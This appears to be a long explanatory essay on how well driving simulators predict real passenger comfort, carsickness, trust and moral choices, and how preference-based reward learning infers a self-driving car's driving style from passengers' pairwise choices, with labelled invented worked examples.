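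The Daimler experiment has other limits. It compared only two configurations, which differed in the position of the car body as well as the strength of the motion, so it can't show that 50% is better than 40% or 70%. All the manoeuvres were within a range that people had found comfortable in earlier research, and the results may not hold for a violent swerve. The comparison was with driving on an empty track at 50 km/h, where nobody was coming up behind. Each person experienced only one setting, so the experiment compared groups and couldn't show whether any individual's preferences carried over.

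### Forty-four other comparisons

The link between fidelity and validity is weak in other simulators too. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, by Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, covers 44 studies that compared simulated driving with driving a vehicle on the road. The simulator achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of the studies and failed to in a third. Taking fidelity into account made the pattern less clear, though the reviewers had hoped it would explain the results.

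The review may overstate the share of simulators that are valid. If most researchers infer validity from a non-significant result, as Himmels and colleagues found, then small studies will tend to report that simulators are valid because the studies are small. The reviewed studies also mostly measured how people drive (speed, lane position and errors), which is weak evidence of how passengers feel.

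A simulator can match real driving on average and still be wrong in particular situations, because errors in different places can cancel out. In *Beyond Basics*, Fernandes, Macedo and Bandeira (2023) had two people drive a desktop simulator and a real car in the Portuguese city of Aveiro, and estimated the car's emissions from its speed and acceleration. The averages, 958 grams in the simulator and 998 on the road, were not significantly different. But the pattern of demand on the engine differed in four of the ten kinds of road situation. They call their work exploratory and say that a real validation would need many more drivers.

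A simulator can also get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. *Comparison of Real and Simulated Driving for a Static Driving Simulator* covers a device that helps drivers catch green lights. The device reduced speeding and fuel use both on the road and in a simulator that didn't move, but the reductions were smaller on the road. None of the measures had absolute validity, and only some had relative validity. Someone using the simulator to decide whether to install the device would have learned that it works but overestimated its benefits.

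Whether motion matters also depends on the task. A project for the U.S. Department of Transportation recreated two real roundabouts and the edge of a small town in Iowa, and had people drive through them on four simulators, three of which ran both with and without motion. Motion had no consistent effect on how people drove or how realistic they found the simulator, while the amount of visual detail had a moderate one. This makes sense if drivers approaching a roundabout rely mainly on what they see. Motion matters more for a passenger judging a lane change, who relies far more on feeling the car move sideways.

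Even in the same simulator, a sharper display can improve the study of one driving task and add nothing to the study of another. *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity* (Himmels, Fischer et al., 2024) describes a test at the German Aerospace Center of three kinds of display that differed greatly in how far away people could read a traffic sign. The display affected how drivers approached a speed limit but not how they approached a stop sign, apparently because they decided when to brake for the stop sign without needing to read it.

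### Carsickness

A simulator that can't reproduce slow movements can't fully reproduce carsickness. This matters for self-driving cars because passengers get carsick more easily than drivers and will want to read or watch films.

Talsma and colleagues compared motion sickness in the same 25 people in a car and in a simulator. In the car, participants solved sudoku puzzles in the passenger seat while a researcher drove up and down a closed road at a Dutch airfield, alternating normal driving with slaloms and stop-and-go driving. On another day, they did the same in a moving simulator. On a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting), their sickness averaged 3.43 in the car and 1.33 in the simulator. Fourteen people had to end the car ride early, while nobody had to end the simulated ride early.

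Talsma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the simulator has relative validity, because people who felt sicker in the car also tended to feel sicker in the simulator (the correlation was 0.57). This is a looser test than the one at Daimler. It shows that the order from least to most sick was roughly the same in both settings, whereas relative validity in Blaauw's sense concerns differences between conditions. The results are less favourable by that standard. Sickness grew at almost the same rate in both settings during normal driving, but significantly faster in the car during provocative driving. This is an interaction between setting and driving style, and an interaction also counted against the crosswise configuration.

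The cause is mostly lack of space. To rock a passenger from side to side, a platform has to travel 2a/(2πf)² from one end to the other, where a is the peak acceleration and f is the number of swings per second. For a modest peak of 1 m/s², that comes to 5 centimetres at one swing per second, 1.3 metres at one swing every five seconds and 5 metres at one every ten. Slow swings, which are the ones that make people sick, therefore need the most space.

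Papaioannou and Shyrokau (2026), in *Does the testing environment matter?*, ran into this limit with a platform that had 67 centimetres of travel. They reproduced the accelerations from a drive on public roads around Delft for 28 people who watched sports videos in the simulator. Sickness at the end averaged 1.07, against 2.74 for a different group of 47 people on the real road. The difference in motion was much larger, as a standard measure that adds up sickening acceleration over the ride was nine to ten times lower in the simulator.

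A simulator can reproduce part of a long push by tilting the cabin so that gravity pulls the passenger sideways. A push of 1 m/s² requires a tilt of about six degrees, but passengers notice if the cabin tilts too fast. Papaioannou and Shyrokau kept the tilt below the level people can detect, so their simulator reproduced even less of the car's slow movements.

They found no difference between the settings in the first eight minutes and no significant difference until the thirteenth minute. They suggest that the simulator may be valid up to a certain level of sickness. That may be true, but everyone starts the ride feeling well, so early sickness ratings would be similar in almost any simulator.

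Two other studies reproduced carsickness better by simulating the road less realistically. In *Moving base driving simulators potential carsickness research*, sixteen people sat blindfolded in a moving simulator for 15 minutes while it swung from side to side at speeds suited to the platform. At one swing every five seconds, their sickness averaged 2.21, higher than in either of the simulators used to recreate a whole drive. The blindfold removed the picture, which can cause a separate sickness unrelated to cars.

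The other is *Test-track and On-road studies*, which covers the same 47 people whom Papaioannou and Shyrokau used for comparison. Besides the road ride, they rode in an automated car around a fenced-off car park. The car averaged 16 km/h, compared with 45 km/h on the road, but an algorithm had designed its path to produce similar accelerations. When the passengers watched a video, their average sickness was 2.34, not far below the 2.74 on the road. The car park looked nothing like the drive through Delft, but that hardly mattered for measuring sickness.

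### Trust, stress and the sense of being there

Recent comparisons of trust and perceived safety are more favourable to realistic simulators. The talk by Himmels and colleagues that covers the traffic-sign test also describes a study at BMW. It compared people's trust in and acceptance of a driver-assistance system on a country road, in a real car and in an advanced simulator with a copy of the same road. The team tested for equivalence using Bayesian methods and concluded that the simulator's results were trustworthy for that set-up. But the results were sensitive to the quality of the motion, so the team would not extend the conclusion to cheaper simulators. They also would not extend it to other levels of automation, including cars that drive themselves without supervision.

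In *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development* (Wei, Becker and colleagues, 2025), 22 professional test drivers rated two lane-keeping systems in a real car and in a simulator that ran the same control software. Their ratings were similar in both for perceived safety, performance and how the systems interacted with them, but differed for how strongly one system intervened and how consistently the other behaved. Wei and colleagues claim absolute validity for most of the ratings and relative validity for those two. However, all the drivers tried the real car first, so they may have remembered their earlier ratings when they rated the simulator. They were also trained to judge cars and had their hands near the wheel, unlike passengers in a driverless taxi.

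What people say about a simulator can also differ from how their bodies react to it. In a doctoral dissertation on simulators and autonomous shuttles, Czaban found that people described the simulator as more stressful than real driving, although their physiological responses were very similar in the two. Whether the simulator seems accurate therefore depends on whether a researcher uses a questionnaire or measures bodily responses. In an older German comparison of perceived risk, people judged the same gap to the car ahead as more critical in two simulators than on a test track. So simulators can make ordinary driving feel more worrying than it does on the road. This is a separate problem from how people behave when they know that a crash can't hurt them.

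Researchers sometimes use presence, the feeling of really being in the virtual place, as a sign that a simulator is good enough. *Simulator Fidelity Influences the Sense of Presence in Driving Simulators* (2022) reports that 50 people felt more present in a higher-fidelity simulator than in a lower-fidelity one. The two simulators differed in both picture and motion, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects, and the paper leaves open how presence relates to behaviour. More equipment doesn't always increase presence. When 31 people used both a modern headset and a much bulkier wall of LED screens, they felt equally present in each. A person can also feel entirely present in a simulator that pushes them harder than a real car would, so presence doesn't show that the motion is accurate.

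### How partial realism can reverse a choice

The errors described so far mostly change the size of an effect. When a choice involves a trade-off, such an error can also change which option appears better. The following example uses invented numbers.

A passenger is stuck behind the stopped vehicle. The car can change lanes briskly into the next small gap, with a peak acceleration of 2.5 m/s², or wait another 60 seconds for a large gap and change lanes gently, with a peak of 0.5 m/s². The passenger dislikes both acceleration and waiting, and values each option at minus the peak acceleration plus 0.025 for every second saved. In a real car, the passenger values the brisk lane change at −2.5 + 0.025 × 60 = −1.0 and the gentle one at −0.5, so they prefer to wait.

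Now suppose the passenger makes the choice in a fixed-base simulator. Nothing pushes them sideways, but the picture and sound make the movement feel 40% as strong as it does in the car. The clock is just as accurate as in the car.

| Setting | Brisk | Gentle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | −2.5 + 1.5 = −1.0 | −0.5 | Gentle |
| Simulator, 40% of the felt acceleration | −1.0 + 1.5 = +0.5 | −0.2 | Brisk |
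| Same simulator, waiting feels half as costly | −1.0 + 0.75 = −0.25 | −0.2 | Gentle |

In the second row, the passenger understands the question and answers honestly, but chooses the brisk lane change. With these numbers, the choice flips whenever the simulator conveys less than 75% of the felt acceleration. Software trained on such choices would learn the wrong driving style.

The last row adds a second flaw. Someone who has agreed to spend an hour in a laboratory may not mind a minute's wait as much as someone on the way to work. If waiting bothers the passenger only half as much as it would in real life, the two errors nearly cancel out and the passenger makes the right choice by a small margin. A careful researcher might then notice that nobody seems to be in a hurry, and let people go home as soon as the ride is over. That would make the wait more realistic, but it would also move the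 study from the last row to the second, and the study would give the wrong answer.

The 40% here refers to what the passenger feels, while the 50% at Daimler was what the machine delivered. If the speed explanation is right, half the physical push felt about as strong as the real one. Full motion would then have felt too strong, which can reverse a choice in the opposite direction. Suppose the brisk lane change saved 100 seconds instead of 60. In the real car, it would be worth 0 and the gentle one −0.5, so the passenger would choose the brisk one. In a simulator that made the acceleration feel one and a half times as strong, the brisk one would be worth −1.25 and the gentle one −0.75, so the passenger would wait.

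A study that asked only about comfort would miss all this. People in the fixed-base simulator still find the gentle lane change more comfortable than the brisk one, as they do on the road, but they may trade comfort against time differently than they would on the road.

### Which questions need which kind of validity

Relative validity is enough when people compare rides in the same simulator. If the simulator makes every ride seem half a point worse, the error cancels out when a passenger compares two rides. So a developer who wants to know which of six lane changes people find most comfortable can use a simulator like Daimler's lengthwise one, even if the claim that it has absolute validity is wrong. If people's choices also depend on time or anything else, relative validity has to be checked for their overall judgement, not just for comfort.

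For some questions, a simulator only needs to get the direction of an effect right. One example is whether the traffic-light device tested in the static simulator reduces speeding. To measure how much a passenger would pay, or how long they would wait, for a gentler ride, the simulator also has to convey the push and the wait in the right proportion to each other.

A simulator needs absolute validity when one side of the comparison lies outside it. For example, a developer may want to know the highest sideways acceleration that most passengers will accept, the share of passengers who will feel sick on the way to work, or how long a distracted driver needs to take back control. The developer may also want to know whether people would rather ride in the automated car than drive themselves. In these cases an error of half a point doesn't cancel out, because it affects only one side of the comparison.

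A correction can sometimes make up for a simulator's lack of absolute validity. Talsma and colleagues suggest multiplying sickness ratings from a simulator by a conversion factor. In their results, average sickness in the car was about 2.6 times that in the simulator, and Papaioannou and Shyrokau's results give about the same ratio. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since one study averaged sickness over the whole ride and the other took the level at the end. Talsma and colleagues expect the factor to depend on the simulator and on how it scales the motion, so each laboratory would have to compare its own simulator with a real car before using a factor.

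To help design cars that adapt to their owners, a simulator has to identify which people want the gentle setting. Group averages from the simulator and the road can match perfectly even if different people prefer gentle driving in each. A correlation of 0.57, like the one for sickness, accounts for only about a third of the variation between people. To find the equivalent figure for lane changes, researchers would have to test the same passengers in both the car and the simulator, in random order, and see whether each person makes the same choice in both.

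## Choices made when nobody can be hurt

Researchers studying comfort can compare the same passengers' choices in a real car and in a simulator, because a brisk lane change on an empty track hurts nobody. They can't do this for a lane change that might end in a crash. If the gap in the next lane is so small that the van behind may not be able to stop in time, a passenger in a simulator can still tell the car to take it, knowing that the worst possible result is a loud noise and a restart.

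What people choose in a dangerous situation depends on what they believe could happen, and participants in a simulator know that researchers may not put them in serious danger. Their choices may therefore express something other than an attitude to danger, such as curiosity or a wish to look decent in front of the researcher. This casts doubt on any simulated choice that involves danger. Better simulator motion can improve answers about comfort, but it wouldn't remove this doubt.

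The argument rests on two premises: that beliefs about consequences change choices, and that researchers cannot supply the consequences. Both are partly true.

### Real stakes and imagined ones

In economics, hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice has real consequences. People can say they would give $30 to protect a wetland without losing anything, and fewer usually agree once a researcher asks for the money. Real stakes don't always make people more cautious or more selfish, so the bias is hard to correct with a simple rule.

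*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, 2018) cites an experiment in which people were more willing to harm others for money when the situation was real than when they imagined it. In their own experiment, Bostyn and two colleagues at Ghent University showed each of 192 students in a laboratory two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. (No mouse got a shock.) Another 83 students only read about the situation, and 34% of them said they would not press the button, compared with 16% of the laboratory group who did not press it.

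The laboratory group had also answered ten written dilemmas a week or two earlier, on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several. Their answers did not significantly predict who pressed the button (odds ratio 1.35, where 1 means no link; p = .406). In the group that only read about the mice, answers to such dilemmas did predict the choice (odds ratio 2.14; p = .030).

Evans (2019) criticised the analysis of this contrast. A significant link in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ. The difference between the two published odds ratios has a z-value of about 0.9, so it could easily be due to chance. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, replied that the laboratory group was large enough to have at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one among the readers. But the laboratory result is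 imprecise enough to fit any odds ratio from about 0.7 to 2.7, including the readers' 2.14.

The timing also differed. The readers answered the mouse question after the written dilemmas, apparently in one sitting, so they may have tried to keep their answers consistent. The students in the laboratory were on average 55% sure that no shocks would come, so the experiment compares an imagined dilemma with one that people thought might be real. Most of the students still felt very uncomfortable, and the team found that doubts about the shocks made no difference to the results.

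*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two later studies with human victims, in which 794 participants chose between letting two people receive painful shocks and shocking a third person instead. All three were working with the researchers, and the shocks were real but minor. This time, answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted what people did, although Psyche's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* reports a two-week gap between the answers and the actions. About a third of the participants changed their choice when they faced it again, mostly to spread the pain more evenly.

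The second experiment differs too much from the first to count as a repeat of it. Still, its result makes it hard to argue from the mouse study that hypothetical answers don't help predict behaviour at all. A moderate link between answers and behaviour may be good enough to compare groups of people, but it is weak evidence about what any one passenger would do.

### Stakes that researchers can supply

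Economists have a good remedy for hypothetical bias when the question is about time or money. They can offer someone twenty choices between a shorter wait and a larger payment, then pick one at random and carry it out. Because any choice could be carried out, the person has a reason to answer all of them honestly. A simulator study could do the same with lane changes, so that a passenger who chose to wait for a large gap would actually leave the laboratory a minute later.

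The remedy works because the researcher can give participants the thing being studied. Researchers can't do that with injury, so they use a substitute, usually money, and the participant's choice then depends on the amount. Suppose, with invented figures, that taking the small gap saves a minute but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a virtual crash, for which the participant loses $20 of their pay. The expected loss is 2 cents. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, the minute is worth 33 cents, so they take the gap. If the fine is $1,000, the expected loss is a dollar and they wait. To set the right fine, the researcher would already have to know how much this person minds a real crash, which is what the study was meant to find out.

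Researchers can give choices real consequences, as the human-shock experiment did, but only mild ones. Studying real driverless taxis doesn't solve this problem, because a passenger who picks a "brisk" setting is choosing among styles that the company already considers safe, and may not think about crashes at all.

### From the page to the headset

A vivid simulation might be the best substitute for real danger. People who see the victims and hear the train may respond more as they would in life than people who read a two-sentence description. Several experiments have compared responses to simulated and written versions.

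In *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014) gave the same people four dilemmas both as text and as animated scenes on an ordinary monitor, on average 102 days apart. In one, a train is heading for a group of people, and the participant can switch it to a track with one person on it. The 34 participants in the analysis approved of sacrificing the one in 76% of the written dilemmas and did it in 95% of the animated ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected stronger emotions to make people less willing to sacrifice anyone.

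The order of the sessions mattered. Of the 19 people who began with text, 11 became more willing to sacrifice one person when they saw the animated scene. Of the 15 who began with the animation, only 4 were more willing in the animation than in the text, and the change in this group was not significant. The comparison also mixes two questions, since people were asked whether the action was appropriate when they read the text, but were asked to act when they saw the animation.

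In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) dealt with part of that problem and found a far larger gap. They used a harsher dilemma, in which the only way to stop a trolley from killing five people is to push a large man off a footbridge. Half of their 40 participants wore a headset and could push the man with a joystick, and 70% of this group did. Of those who read the dilemma, 20% called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it. In a second study with 60 members of the public, 63% of those in the headset pushed the man, while 10% of those who read the dilemma called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it. So the gap remains even when people are asked what they would do, not only what they approve of.

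The headset also raised people's heart rates by about five beats a minute, while the text hardly changed them. That suggests the scene affected people even though they knew it was artificial. It doesn't show that they acted as they would on a real bridge, and heart rate did not predict who pushed. A voice in the headset also suggested pushing the man and told participants to do it now if they were going to. Some may have taken this as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. In another footbridge experiment, *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*, some people who used the headset attributed their choice to error or impulse, but nobody who answered on paper did.

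People's choices in traffic dilemmas seem to depend much less on the medium. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies, with 85 and 93 people, in which a car approached two obstacles and the participant chose which to spare. The versions ranged from words on a desktop screen to a realistic street in a headset. Across all of them, people spared children about 90% of the time and the elderly about 10%. They spared the elderly somewhat more often in the realistic street, perhaps because the figures looked younger than the word "elderly" suggests. The comparison of headset and desktop was too imprecise to rule out that the display affected how much age counted.

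The time available to respond mattered more. When participants had 1.2 to 1.6 seconds instead of about four, the victims' age influenced their choices less. Participants may have misjudged who was in the road or run out of time to weigh the choice.

The results may differ because Sütfeld and colleagues asked which of the two to spare in every version, while Patil and colleagues and Francis and colleagues compared a written opinion with an act. The footbridge dilemma also offers a choice between killing someone with one's own hands and letting others die, whereas a driver who must hit one of two people can't avoid doing harm. Agreement between text and headset results is no evidence that either matches what people would do on the road, because nobody could be hurt in either.

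*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, December 2025) reviews 29 papers, 26 of them experiments. People were generally more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in virtual reality, but the size of the difference varied widely. In the footbridge dilemma, one experiment found a gap of 12 percentage points between headset and text, and others found more than 50. The cause is still unclear. One team replaced the push with a gesture, expecting a less violent act to be easier to perform, but the share of people who sacrificed the victim was almost the same (53% and 55%).

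Many participants in the studies reviewed chose to sacrifice themselves. In one driving study, 70% did so when the alternative was to hit five to seven pedestrians, and in another about four-fifths did when children were involved. In a third study, with only 15 people, nobody did. The lack of danger should distort choices about self-sacrifice most, since participants who choose to die in a headset aren't harmed. The high figures also fit poorly with people's reluctance to buy a car that would sacrifice them.

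The other result comes from an experiment that gave drivers two seconds, in poor visibility, to avoid five pedestrians. Even when the other path was empty, only 62.5% of drivers avoided them. Presumably none of the rest wanted to hit five people. Their steering reflected what they could see and do in two seconds, and a program that treated it as a preference would learn that some drivers would rather hit five people than take an empty path.

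### Dilemmas and ordinary driving

The best-known survey of such choices is the Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It showed visitors simple drawings of a self-driving car about to crash and asked whom the car should spare. As Sütfeld and colleagues summarise the results, visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for sparing people who were obeying the law, women, the physically fit and those of higher social status.

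A common objection is that such dilemmas almost never arise in everyday driving. A real car rarely has to choose between two certain deaths, and it can usually brake. It cannot reliably tell a person's social status. Most of its decisions concern speed and distance, such as how early to start a lane change. People's answers may also depend on how researchers word the question. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgment in simulated traffic, notes that these dilemmas are especially sensitive to wording.

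The reply is that ordinary driving also divides risk between people, in tiny amounts. When a car passes a stopped vehicle, keeping further away protects anyone who might step out from behind it but brings the car closer to a van in the next lane. A dilemma exaggerates that trade-off so that people notice it. Sütfeld and colleagues think such studies can show where people's intuitions conflict with the rules, as they do in Germany, where a government ethics commission ruled out considering a victim's age or gender. They do not offer their results as a blueprint for cars.

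This is a good reason to ask people about risk to others, but a poor reason to copy their answers into a car. Someone who would save a child rather than an adult, if one of them had to die, may not want cars to leave adults less room than children. Four experiments in Pucci and Gagliardi's review came closer to real driving by using chances of injury instead of certain deaths. Participants decided whether a car should swerve into a wall, endangering its driver, or carry on towards five pedestrians. They were more willing to swerve when the driver's risk was low or the pedestrians' risk was high. Their answers at least concern the right kind of quantity, the chance of injury, though the risks were still imaginary.

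### A ball in the road

All these experiments ask people to choose, but in a simulated emergency a driver may act before having time to think that the danger isn't real. Reactions might therefore carry over from simulator to road even where considered choices don't.

Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021), in *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, tested this with 41 drivers. Twenty-eight drove a Citroën around a private circuit and, a few weeks later, drove a copy of the circuit in a moving-base simulator. The other 13 drove only the simulator. Everyone had to hold a set speed. Twice, while they were driving at 60 km/h, a gym ball one metre across suddenly crossed the road just ahead.

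While the road was clear, the drivers kept their speed equally well in the real car and the simulator, and the researchers found no difference in heart rate, breathing or sweating. When the ball appeared, the drivers' heart rates rose by about five beats a minute in the real car, with no comparable rise in the simulator. They also breathed faster in the real car, and their skin showed a stress response that was missing in the simulator. They turned the wheel more in the real car and braked 20% more often in the simulator.

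People did respond to a simulated ball that could not damage anything, but not in the same way as they would in a real car. A developer who used the simulator to learn how people avoid obstacles would expect too much braking and too little swerving.

Lack of fear may not be the whole explanation. Drivers moved the simulator's wheel more than the real one even on a clear road, so the steering probably felt different, and that alone could discourage a swerve. The 28 drivers had also encountered the ball on the track before using the simulator. The 13 newcomers' heart rates also reacted less than those in the real car, which helps to rule out familiarity as the cause, but their skin response did not differ significantly from the real-car group's. A gym ball on a closed circuit is a mild danger, so the gap could be wider with a child or a truck.

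The drivers also filled in a questionnaire about how present they felt. On three of its six scales they rated the simulator above the real car, although the paper's abstract states the reverse. People seem able to feel thoroughly present in a place without feeling that it could hurt them.

### Harm that is too convincing

Better technology might close this gap by making virtual danger feel real, but the philosophers Erick Ramirez and Scott LaBarge argue that this would create a moral problem. Their Equivalence Principle, as Pucci and Gagliardi report it, is that if it would be wrong to give someone an experience in reality, it is also wrong to give them a simulated one that they treat as real. A person who pushes a man off a convincing virtual bridge may come away traumatised. Ramirez and LaBarge also think the footbridge scenario trains people to see another person's body as a tool.

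The mouse experiment gives some support to the first worry. Nobody harmed a mouse, yet 59 students gave their discomfort the highest possible rating.

The principle permits a good deal. Rolling a gym ball in front of consenting drivers was acceptable on a real track, so it is acceptable in a simulator. Near misses, hard braking and small gaps can be acceptable for the same reason, and they matter more to the design of a car than footbridge dilemmas do. Researchers can also warn participants and let them stop at any time. They can end the scene before the impact, because participants will already have made their choice. Warnings are less useful in studies of sudden hazards, because they spoil the surprise.

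Another answer is that today's dilemmas are too artificial to fall under the principle. Ramirez has criticized them as evidence on much the same grounds, noting that participants in Patil and colleagues' experiment looked down on the railway from mid-air and went through eight scenes in quick succession. But anyone who defends the experiments this way gives up much of their value, because if a scene is harmless because nobody takes it seriously, the choices people make in it are weak evidence of what they would do in real danger.

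### When the answers differ

Suppose a passenger writes in a questionnaire that the car should wait for a large gap, and then, in a headset, tells it to take a small one. The second answer is not necessarily the true one, even though the headset is more like a car than the questionnaire is. The mouse experiment offers some support for trusting it, since real cages and virtual scenes both shifted people's choices towards harming one to spare several. But they may have done so for different reasons. The cages added a possible victim, while the headset added sights, sounds, a time limit and sometimes a voice with a suggestion, but no real consequences.

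The passenger's two answers show that the medium affects the choice, but not which answer is closer to what the passenger would want in a real car. Both could be wrong. Finding out would require a third answer, given when the van really could hit them. Researchers may not put a passenger in that danger, so a developer needs another basis for deciding how small a gap the car may take.

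## How software learns a driving style from people's choices

Developers have to rule out dangerously small gaps themselves, but they can let passengers choose between two safe lane changes. The car can't ask passengers before every manoeuvre, so its planner needs a reward function to score the possible drives and pick the best one.

Even specialists find it hard to write reward functions, the formulas that score how well software performs a task. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked eleven specialists to set the eight weights in a formula for landing a simulated spacecraft. Those who worked without extra help made about 50 adjustments each, and software trained on their formulas hit the landing pad 20% of the time. Software trained on the formula that comes with the program succeeds every time. A passenger is even less likely to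 know how many seconds of waiting are as bad as one m/s² of sideways acceleration. But nearly anyone can watch two drives and say which they prefer, and software can work out the formula from those answers.

### From choices to a formula

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses a method that many later papers share. An engineer describes each drive by a few measurements, called features, such as speed, position in the lane and distance to other vehicles. A drive's score is a weighted sum of its features. Only the weights differ from person to person, so the software has to estimate them.

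Two features are enough for the passenger stuck behind the stopped vehicle:

score = −w × peak acceleration + 0.025 × seconds saved

The unknown weight w measures how much the passenger minds being pushed sideways. A passenger with a weight of 1.0 would need to save 40 seconds to accept an extra 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration, while one with a weight of 0.4 would need to save only 16.

People sometimes choose the drive with the lower score, especially when the two are close. The model therefore predicts only the chance of each choice:

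chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is a logistic function, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the choice model behind it in 1952. Two drives with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A drive that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance.

As before, the brisk lane change peaks at 2.5 m/s² and saves 60 seconds, while the gentle one peaks at 0.5 m/s² and saves no time. If w is 1.0, the brisk lane change scores 0.5 points lower than the gentle one, and the passenger chooses the brisk one 38% of the time. If w is 0.4, the brisk one scores 0.7 points higher, and the passenger chooses it 67% of the time.

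Each answer is therefore evidence about w, and Bayes' rule determines how much the software should change its beliefs. The software multiplies its belief in each possible weight by the chance that a passenger with that weight would give the answer it received, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose it considers only two weights, 1.0 and 0.4, and starts with 50% belief in each. If the passenger picks the brisk lane change, belief in 0.4 rises from 50% to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.38), or 64%. If they pick the gentle one next time, it falls to 49%. Real software has to consider many weights at once, so Bıyık and Sadigh represented the current belief with a sample of 1,000 possible sets of weights.

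### Choosing the next question

Many pairs of drives give the software almost no useful information. For example, nearly everyone prefers a smooth drive to a crash, so that choice reveals little about how one passenger differs from another. Researchers therefore have the software pick each new pair based on the answers so far.

One way to pick the next pair of drives is called volume removal. After each answer, every possible weight loses some of its probability, and it loses more if it made that answer unlikely. The software looks for the pair whose answer will remove the most probability. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that the best pair by this standard is two identical drives. Every weight gives each answer a 50% chance, so either answer removes half the probability, and no pair can remove more. But the software learns nothing, because every weight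 loses the same proportion. The method had worked in earlier studies only because the computer's search usually got stuck on some other pair before finding this one.

Bıyık and colleagues recommend information gain instead. Information gain is the software's uncertainty about the passenger's answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain on average if the passenger's weights were known. Two identical drives score zero, because knowing the weights would not help predict the answer. A pair scores high when the software can't predict the answer but the passenger finds it easy to decide.

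If a passenger's weight is equally likely to be 1.0 or 0.4, the question about the brisk and gentle lane changes yields about 0.06 bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Suppose instead that the brisk lane change peaked at 3.5 m/s² and saved 84 seconds. A passenger with a weight of 1.0 would choose it 29% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.4 would choose it 71% of the time. This question yields about 0.13 bits, roughly twice as much, because the two options differ more and people answer more consistently.

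Choosing questions by information gain can lead to comparisons between absurd drives. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues show a pair selected this way. In one drive the car repeatedly crashes into another vehicle, and in the other it leaves the road and starts driving backwards. The answer would help to separate the weight on collisions from the weight on staying in the lane, but no passenger will face that choice. Katz and colleagues instead showed only drives that would be the best possible for someone with a plausible set of weights. This also seems wise because simulators probably reproduce violent manoeuvres worst.

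Questions also take up people's time, so Bıyık and colleagues' method stops asking when the expected benefit of another answer no longer justifies the time it takes. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) applies a similar test while the car is driving. The software asks a person to choose between two next actions, such as moving left or slowing down, only if the answer is likely to improve the drive by more than a set amount.

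### More answers, same error

The method assumes that passengers judge the same drive that the software has on record, but this assumption fails in a simulator that conveys only 40% of the acceleration. The recorded peak for the brisk lane change is 2.5 m/s², but the passenger feels only 1.0 m/s². Someone whose true weight is 1.0 will then choose as someone with a weight of 0.4 would in a real car, taking the brisk lane change 67% of the time instead of 38%.

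Suppose this passenger makes ten comparisons in the simulator and picks the brisk lane change seven times, about as often as expected. Each brisk choice multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by 0.668 / 0.378, or 1.77. Each gentle choice multiplies them by 0.332 / 0.622, or 0.53. Starting from even odds, the result is

1.77⁷ × 0.53³ ≈ 8.2

This gives the wrong weight a probability of 89%. If the passenger goes on to make 14 brisk choices out of 20, that probability rises to 98.5%. After 67 brisk choices out of 100, the odds in favour of the wrong weight are about 40 million to one.

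The software had only two weights to choose from. In the next table, w can take any value, and the table shows its standard 95% confidence interval if 67% of the choices were brisk.

| Comparisons in the simulator | Range for w |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.3 to 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 to 0.47 |

After ten comparisons, the range is wide enough to include the true value of 1.0. After a hundred, it no longer does, because the extra answers reduce the random error and narrow the range around the wrong value.

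Better questions don't help either, because the choices depend only on w multiplied by the share of the acceleration that the passenger feels. A weight of 1.0 with 40% of the acceleration felt gives the same product as a weight of 0.4 with all of it felt, so no number of choices in this simulator can distinguish the two. Using the pair that gives 0.13 bits would lead the software to the wrong weight about twice as fast. The missing figure has to come from elsewhere, for instance from a smaller number of choices in a real car.

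A simulator that weakened everything equally would do less harm. If waiting also felt only 40% as bad, the passenger would choose the brisk lane change 45% of the time. Software that estimated both weights would find the right trade-off between time and comfort. Its only error would be to model the passenger's answers as rather inconsistent.

### The first driving experiments

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) did the main early work on driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They wanted an alternative to learning from demonstrations, since people may be unable to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre that they would like the car to perform. Their software composed pairs of drives from scratch, including the movements of other vehicles, and chose them by volume removal. It found the right weights faster than software that asked random questions or picked from a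 ready-made list. They then tried it on real people. In her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), Sadigh uses the method to ask people which of two manoeuvres is safer, instead of asking them to rate a manoeuvre's safety from 1 to 10.

When Bıyık and Sadigh timed this approach on a driving task, people would have had to wait 79 seconds for each pair to be composed. Preparing ten pairs at a time cut this to between five and six seconds per pair. Ten highly informative pairs may amount to nearly the same question, so their best method began with 200 good candidates, then repeatedly found the two most alike and dropped the less informative one until ten were left.

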